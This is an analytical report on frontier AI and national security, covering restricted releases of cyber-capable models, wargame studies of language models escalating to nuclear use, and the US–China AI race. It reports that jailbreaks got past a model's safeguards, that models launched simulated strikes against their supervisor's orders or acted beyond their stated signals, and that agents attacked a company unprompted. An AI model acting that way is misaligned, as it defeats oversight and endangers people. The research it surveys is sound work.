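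Speed doesn't help defenders protect a system that nobody can patch. The NCSC advises replacing such systems or taking them offline if they face the internet, which is difficult for armed forces that keep equipment for decades. Frontier AI is therefore likely to help organisations that have modern software and a good security team, and to hurt those with neither. Attackers would gain most in the first months after a new capability spreads.

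Intelligence agencies are in an awkward position because they can either report a flaw for repair or keep it for spying. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw, the NSA can no longer use it abroad.

### Who decides when to release a model?

When Anthropic, a private company, restricted access to Mythos, it chose who would get a head start in repairing their software. It also became responsible for guarding the model, and the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that unauthorised users soon gained access through a contractor. Governments usually make such decisions about weapons, but Anthropic could make this one because it had built the model and no law required it to ask permission.

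Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, to the public. Amazon soon reported a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that it said gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic then switched both off for every customer (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

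The export controls, meant to keep Mythos 5 from foreigners, also cut off some NSA analysts. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic promised in return to work with officials on security for future models and to report malicious use, and the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

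Developers still do much of the work of judging their own models' cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI put Astra in this class and required extra safeguards before release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra declined 91.5 percent of attempts to jailbreak it for hacking, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. It failed to decline about one attempt in twelve, and a determined attacker can keep trying.

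Decisions about whether to release a model matter less once anyone can download a similar one. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that this is already happening. In July, AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. Restricting a model could still give defenders several months to fix their software before a similar open model appears. After that, no company or government could switch off the copies people had downloaded.

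## Do language models push towards escalation in a crisis?

Language models often escalate in simulated crises, but how far they go depends heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the prompt. In the best-known study, 95 percent of games reached nuclear use, but in a much larger set of one-off decisions, no model chose it more than 2 percent of the time. No government has said that it would let a model order a nuclear strike, so the more realistic worry is that models will influence the people who could order one.

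### A tournament between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a defence scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. He based the states loosely on the early Cold War, giving one better technology and more warheads and the other a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

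On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention, called a signal, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, which ran from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne numbered the options for scoring, but the models were given only descriptions in words. When a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that a simulated accident would raise the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident was told that it was unintended.

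Payne counted tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 percent of games, and strategic threats, such as a threat to destroy cities, in 76 percent. The models differed widely. The wins below exclude games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Games with tactical use | Games with strategic threats | Games with all-out nuclear war |
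|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it won 75 percent of its games, including all three against Claude, and crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use every time. In one game, over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn. It reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

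Claude's signals matched its actions 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear options begin, 70 percent of its actions went further than it had signalled.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, not even a symbolic gesture. Models did choose to return all their forces to their pre-crisis positions 45 times, about 7 percent of all choices, so Payne's conclusion that no model chose accommodation or withdrawal is slightly too strong. Threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. After an action at the level of tactical use or above, opponents de-escalated 18 percent of the time according to the main text, or in 4 of 28 cases (about 14 percent) according to a table in the appendix.

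### How much of this came from the rules?

The scoring rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A side won outright once it was five points ahead. Nuclear fighting weakened both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the score, and neither side could win by negotiating peace. It is therefore not very surprising that no model offered concessions.

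Another rule made using nuclear weapons more attractive. Until one side had used one, a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat. The models weren't shown the scoring numbers, but they were shown past actions and their results, so they could have inferred that the rules rewarded escalation.

Some of the prompts also pushed towards nuclear war. In one scenario, each side read that its opponent was about to launch a first strike and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another included the line that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Both scenarios had deadlines, while the games without deadlines used different scenarios, about alliances and rising powers. GPT-5.2's rise from winning no games to winning 75 percent therefore combines the effects of the deadline and the scenario, as Payne acknowledges.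 The game over mineral deposits is the best evidence that deadlines matter by themselves, because its prompt didn't mention nuclear weapons, although it did specify that the side holding more territory at the deadline would take everything.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Both all-out nuclear wars the table lists for GPT-5.2 were accidents. The model had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes in one case and a final warning in the other, and the game escalated both to all-out war. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, which it did in the first-strike scenario. Jacobs's press article *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* wrongly presents the accidents as choices the models made against their own reasoning.

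The 95 percent figure probably needs some discounting too. It covers every action from tactical use upwards, and two of the higher options are threats rather than strikes. It may also include games in which a model crossed the tactical-use threshold because of an accident.

But the rules didn't force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The models also kept their distinctive habits when they swapped countries, which suggests they weren't just acting out the character in the prompt.

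The bigger problem is the small number of games. GPT-5.2's two win rates are based on four and eight games. All three models also have successors, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 may play differently.

### The experiments of 2024

Payne built on earlier work with weaker models. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put eight fictional nations in a 14-turn simulation. One model controlled all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each, and scored the actions from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

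All five models escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario, which began without any conflict. All five also tended to build up their armed forces. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, and strikes made up about 0.2 percent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

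The exception was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear strikes. Its explanation for one strike was that many countries have nuclear weapons, followed by "We have it! Let's use it." These results show how much the later training matters, though no developer would sell this version to an army.

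Rivera's experiment had no human players to compare the models with. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised an American president in a simulated crisis near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group. In the second, an American AI weapon has misfired and caused casualties among the militia. Three GPT models played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of advisers.

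The models and the experts agreed on roughly half of the 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequencies on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were not closer to the experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts in some setups, but in the first move all three were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. These results are more mixed than the description in Payne's paper, which says the study found models "significantly more aggressive" than people.

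Two other findings matter more for anyone who wants to use models as stand-ins for people. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Whether the prompt described them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference.

Simple changes to instructions or settings can reduce escalation, at least in a small model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) used Mistral 7B to repeat part of Rivera's experiment. Telling the model to write down thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Turning down the setting that controls how random its answers are cut the score by 48 percent.

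Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten runs of each setup are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. If fifty words can make a model escalate less, a different fifty can presumably make it escalate more. In Lamparth's game, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, which put protecting American troops first and avoiding escalation third.

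### Tests on newer models

CSIS and the AI company Scale AI tested models with separate questions instead of long games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios for *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* and varied the countries in them to make more than 66,000 questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to give more aggressive advice to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia.

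*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study by mostly the same team, tested eight models on decisions about nuclear weapons, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

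These figures conflict less with Payne's than they seem to. The benchmark scores single answers, while Payne counts games with at least one nuclear strike. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions per game. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, the deadlines and how each side reacts to the other.

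The benchmark's most worrying result may be how much the answers varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Answers also varied by country, with models choosing a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since the two countries have different nuclear doctrines.

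The language used can also change whether a model chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single move in the last round of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching always won and carried no risk of retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs, even when it was already far ahead. In that position, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Several models refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. This makes the test weaker evidence of what a model would advise if it believed the war was real.

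*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not reduce this risk.

The evidence on the models of late 2026 is thin. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which a country could save 1,000 of its own civilians only by bombing a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5. This is one blogger's experiment with conventional weapons, but the gap is large enough to deserve a proper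 study. The differences between the models also suggest that results from one model in a family are a poor guide to the others.

### Do these games tell us about people or about models?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as wargames. Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Reddie designs wargames at Berkeley. They say a wargame is meant to show how people judge a situation under pressure, including what they ignore and how they argue with their colleagues. A game between two models has no people in it, so it only produces data about models, and a planner can't use it to predict how a crisis between Washington and Beijing would go.

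They also think the models' behaviour comes from their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. In public, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would, and officials voice their doubts only in private. A model trained on the public record therefore learns a one-sided picture of how leaders think. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024 but said it still needed testing.

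This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Developers train their models on much of the same text, yet the models behave very differently. GPT-4 never launched a nuclear weapon in a simulation where GPT-4-Base did so regularly, so later training must also matter.

Payne suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards the answers people prefer, made GPT-5.2 restrained and that the deadlines overcame the restraint. Panda and Reddie describe him as blaming escalation on this training, but his hypothesis is closer to the opposite. No one has directly tested either idea. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows the cause.

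### Could a model's advice sway a leader?

Panda and Reddie's objection is a convincing warning against using these games to predict how human leaders will behave. It doesn't address the worry about using models for advice, because a general who asks a model for options needs to know about the model's own tendencies.

Central Command reportedly used Claude to simulate battles during the Iran war. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, told reporters that major powers use AI in wargaming but that it is unclear how much they rely on it for real military decisions. According to Jacobs, Zhao expects planners to rely on AI most when time is extremely short. GPT-5.2 also became most aggressive under those conditions, which leave people the least time to resist automation bias.

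A model could influence officials' decisions without recommending a strike. It might list a nuclear threat as one of four reasonable options, which would make the threat look more normal than it is. An official who disliked the first answer could ask again and might get a different one. If staff use a model to play an adversary such as North Korea, it may overstate or understate that country's readiness to use nuclear weapons, and there have been too few real nuclear crises to check its portrayal against.

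Nobody yet knows how much any of this would change a leader's decision. In Payne's and Rivera's games the models acted as the leaders, and in the CSIS benchmark nobody had to act on the answers. Jensen and colleagues list experiments with people and models working together as future research. A useful experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and vary how aggressive the advice was. For now, the case for caution rests mostly on the instability of the models' answers and on experiments in other fields on people's trust in machines.

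In the meantime, an agency could take two easy precautions. It could put each question to a model several times, with and without a deadline, and show the user how much the answers vary. It could also ask the model for the strongest argument for backing down, since the models in Payne's tournament never made a concession on their own.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying words, to leave any decision about nuclear use to people, according to a count Jensen and colleagues published in August 2026. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

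The most prominent of these statements came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it set up no inspections. Rivera and colleagues note that members of Congress had introduced a bill in 2023 to require human oversight of American nuclear decisions.

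Such promises are easy to make because no nuclear power has much reason to hand over the decision. They are also hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but software is easy to copy and change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also points out that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model would make choices that lead to catastrophic escalation.

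The statement by Biden and Xi also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep the promise and still rely on a model to summarise the intelligence and draft the options. Governments could reduce that risk without a treaty by marking which parts of a nuclear briefing came from a model, so the president would at least know when to ask for a second opinion.

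## Should AI development be treated as a defence priority?

There is a good case for governments to protect frontier models from theft and to learn how to use them. The case for racing to build much more powerful AI before China does is weaker, because it depends on four premises that are all disputed:

1. Advanced AI could give a country a large, perhaps decisive, military advantage.
2. The leading developer country can turn its lead into that advantage before rivals catch up.
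3. A rival, usually China, will pursue such AI whatever the United States does.
4. A government effort makes it more likely that the United States will lead, and will do so safely.

According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, many American policymakers now think that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, will gain a lasting strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

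The argument needs all four premises. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be about 41 percent sure that all four are true. That could still justify acting, since people insure against much less likely disasters. But it strengthens the case for policies that would be useful even if a premise is false.

### Could AI give a decisive military advantage?

Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts. A country with superintelligence would in effect have billions of tireless scientists and engineers. If it set them to work on weapons, it might make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

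Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with technology he puts 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

The Gulf War may be a poor guide, though. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle pointed out that US Marines had very low losses despite fighting in much older tanks than the Army's. He concluded that better technology was so devastating because the Iraqis also made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. A more skilled enemy might have done much better against the same weapons.

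China and Russia also have nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome them by using better sensors to find submarines and tiny drones to sabotage launchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less certain. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he worries that powerful AI might track submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear forces or attack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that all of this may be infeasible but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

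Disarming a nuclear power would be hard even with AI. Suppose a country has 100 warheads, and AI gives an attacker a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per warhead it is 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten chance that at least one survives. The attacker would also have to trust these estimates without ever rehearsing the real strike. But the technology could be dangerous even if such an attack weren't feasible, because a government that feared losing its weapons might use them early.

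RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, takes a more cautious view of the same possibility. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not respond with a cyberattack of its own. The other four problems were a shift in the balance of power, help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, AI that acts outside human control, and instability caused by the race to develop AGI.

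Cyberattack is probably the most plausible route to a sudden advantage, because models have improved at hacking so quickly. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had proved AI models to be tools of "national strategic consequence". That seems right, but such tools don't necessarily decide wars, and the hardest public test of models' hacking skills used a network that nobody was defending.

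### From a lead in the laboratory to a lead in the field

The second premise depends mostly on how fast AI improves. Aschenbrenner argues that AI will eventually do AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. A few months' lead could then become an enormous gap in ability. Amodei also worries about such a runaway advantage, which is less speculative than in 2024. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models help to build their successors.

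Military history gives more reason for doubt. Mitre cites Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) to support the claim that adopting a technology well usually matters more than inventing it. For example, Britain first used tanks in 1916, but in 1940 Germany combined them with radios and aircraft to defeat France, whose army had at least as many tanks.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the premise, because their power is not in doubt. The United States was the only country to have them from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948 or building its own bomb. Aschenbrenner could reply that the early American arsenal was small and that superintelligence could do much more than destroy cities. But a government must also be willing to use its advantage, and the American government was not willing to start a nuclear war to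 keep its monopoly.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemicals, which looked like the industry of the future. But the United States did more to spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, partly by training large numbers of ordinary engineers, and it became the leading industrial power. Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their main case. They found that electricity's military effects took decades to arrive and depended on a broad industrial base.

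In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. War involves many tasks of both kinds, since a program can check whether an exploit works but not, in advance, whether a campaign will make an enemy give up.

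The delay before soldiers can use a model also matters. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, and its partnership to put the model on classified networks came eight months later. That is longer than most current estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. The Chinese military has delays of its own, so what counts is the difference between the two:

*Lead in use = lead in development + rival's adoption time − own adoption time*

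Suppose American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American forces need 18 months to adopt a new model and Chinese forces need 12, American forces will have the capability one month earlier. If American forces need 24 months, Chinese forces will have it first. Cutting American adoption time by six months would gain American forces as much time over Chinese forces as extending the development lead by six months, and would probably be easier.

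Ding's research suggests that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, which would favour the United States. But the Pentagon also struggles to adopt them. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former Navy secretary criticises the department's rigid and divided structure. He thinks it is a strategic error to wait for a "messianic" AGI when existing models have uneven but useful abilities.

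The case for treating AI development as a defence priority is strongest for cyber operations, since copies of a hacking model need no factories, crews or spare parts. It is much weaker for drones, ships and missile defence, because countries still have to build them.

### How far behind is China?

Chinese developers are probably about half a year behind US developers, though the gap changed a lot during 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year and fell to 6 percent in June. In July the Beijing startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

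The American lead then grew. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the change came from a new scoring method that made Chinese models look slightly worse. Epoch AI put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which was not the newest American model. Tom's Hardware expects that the gap could reach nine months.

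These comparisons cover public models. American companies keep stronger ones for themselves or selected customers, so the gap between the best systems may be different.

Access to computing power explains much of this. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that China could compete by building somewhat worse but good enough chips and far more power stations. He noted that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. So far the chips seem to have been a bigger obstacle than he expected. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and in late 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is trying to switch to Huawei chips.

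Chinese developers have also learned from American models through distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused them of doing this on a large scale. Several Chinese companies dispute how much it contributed to their progress. If the agencies are right, the third premise is partly wrong. A rival that learns from the leader's models will speed up when the leader does, so China's progress would depend partly on America's.

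### What does China say it wants?

Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would make an extraordinary effort "if and when" it woke up to AGI, but admitted that he did not know its intentions. Amodei considers the Party the most serious threat because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and a surveillance state. Those are good reasons to worry about what the Party would do with a lead in AI, but they don't show how hard it is trying to get one.

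Chinese policy has put much of its emphasis on using AI. The "AI+" plan that China's State Council published in August 2025 set targets for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It did not set a date for achieving AGI. However, some Chinese companies say AGI is their goal, and the government could be funding secret work on it.

The Party has also begun to write openly about losing control of AI. In November 2026 its theory journal, Qiushi, published Qing Yuan's essay *How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance*. Qing warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet,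 according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. Qing also worries that military AI command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict.

The essay is not an offer to stop. Qing also attacks unnamed countries for repeated export controls and for treating AI too broadly as a security matter, complaints that serve China's interest in getting chips. The proposed cooperation starts with subjects of "low sensitivity", such as climate warnings and disaster relief. But the essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders haven't considered the danger. Two months earlier, the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that worried researchers at Anthropic.

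### How racing can create the threat it answers

A security dilemma arises when one country's defensive preparations look like a threat to another, which then makes preparations of its own. A small game shows how this could happen with AI. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to hold back on the most dangerous development or to race. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to A, then to B. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters at first.

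| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Each can then point to the other's programme as proof that it was right to race. This can happen even if neither wants domination, and an outsider can't tell from the racing alone which country, if either, does.

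Now suppose inspectors have an 80 percent chance of detecting cheating early enough for the other side to catch up, leaving both with the same result as if both had raced. A country that races while the other holds back now gets 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 on average, and the country that held back gets 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1.8, 2.4 |
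| **A races** | 2.4, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

A country that cheats on a partner that holds back now gets 2.4, less than the 3 it would get by holding back too. With these numbers, any detection rate above 50 percent is enough to make cheating on such a partner the worse choice. Verification does not guarantee restraint, because A should still race if it is sure that B will. But it makes restraint reasonable for a country that has some trust in the other. In the second table, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that B will.

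The danger of losing control of AI could have a similar effect even without inspectors. Suppose racing alone carries some risk of a disaster that is worth 0 to everyone. If that risk is above 25 percent, the prize of 4 is worth less than 3 on average, and a country does better to hold back if its rival does. In the lectures *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 50 percent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. If leaders in both countries believed him, the payoffs would change without any treaty. That is why it matters whether Qing's warning reflects what Chinese leaders think.

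The game leaves out the race between companies within each country, and the fact that the leading country has more to lose from a freeze than the one behind. Mitre adds that perceptions can matter as much as the technology. A government might act on a false belief that its rival is about to win.

### Does a government effort make leading safer?

Aschenbrenner argues that the main benefit of a lead is time. If the United States were two years ahead, it could stop for six months at a critical moment to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. With a two-month lead, it would have to keep going. He also argues that companies' security is so poor that China could easily steal their models and methods, which would wipe out any lead. This security argument is the best part of his case for government involvement, because few companies can defend themselves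 against a foreign intelligence service without help.

Tarun Chhabra, an Anthropic executive, made a related argument to the Senate, saying that access to advanced AI chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Amodei wants democracies to deny China chips and to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting chips because Chinese models compete with its own, but the chip shortages of late 2026 suggest that the argument about computing power is largely correct.

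A lead in AI improves safety only if whoever holds it is willing to use it up by slowing down. Amodei now wants to do so, and his September essay calls for slower progress in AI capabilities, partly because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July without anyone asking them to. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers need to pace themselves, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

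But Amodei also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they lead by six or seven months, they would need a much larger lead or Chinese cooperation to slow down by the year or two he wants.

Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down how large it would need to be, and none had a clear answer. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that the obstacle is mainly psychological. Chinese models have consistently been months behind, yet each new Chinese success in some other area revives the fear that China is about to win. If this is right, a bigger lead may not make the United States more willing to slow down. Krasodomski's Chatham House article *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that Amodei's warning deserves attention but should not be used as a pretext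 for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

Official American policy shows little sign of a plan to use the lead for safety. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, opens with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for the Pentagon described military AI as a race and told staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. These documents support research on AI reliability, but Hegseth's instruction is nearly the opposite of how Aschenbrenner wanted a lead to be used.

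### A Manhattan Project for AI

The most ambitious policy is a crash programme. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI as its first recommendation. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

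Aschenbrenner had also called for a government-led project in his essay, and expected the state to take over much of the work of the leading laboratories. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, Dubach points out that this depends on rapid progress, decisive military stakes and AI that people can control. Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and thinks later research on deceptive AI undermines Aschenbrenner's optimism about control.

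The comparison with the first Manhattan Project is weak in some ways. That project had a clear goal, whereas AGI has no agreed test. Private companies would not have paid for the bomb, but investors already spend more on AI each year than the bomb cost in total, even after adjusting for inflation. The state could add security, electricity, and legal powers to make companies cooperate, which carry their own dangers. In a November 2025 executive order, Trump compared the urgency of his Genesis Mission to that of the Manhattan Project, but the order set up a platform for scientific research in the Energy Department and did not launch a race to AGI.

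The case for a crash programme depends on all four premises more than the case for any other policy does. If China were not already racing, a public American programme to achieve dominance would give it a strong reason to start.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose a Manhattan-style project because they think China would respond to a US attempt to build a weapon that could dominate it by spying on the project, sabotaging it with cyberattacks and perhaps bombing the data centres. The United States would do the same to China. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. They propose that governments make it stable by explaining which projects they would attack and how, and by building their own data centres away from cities.

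Aschenbrenner also expects countries to be strongly tempted to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival pulls permanently ahead. He sees this temptation as one of the main dangers of the race, while Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to use it to encourage restraint.

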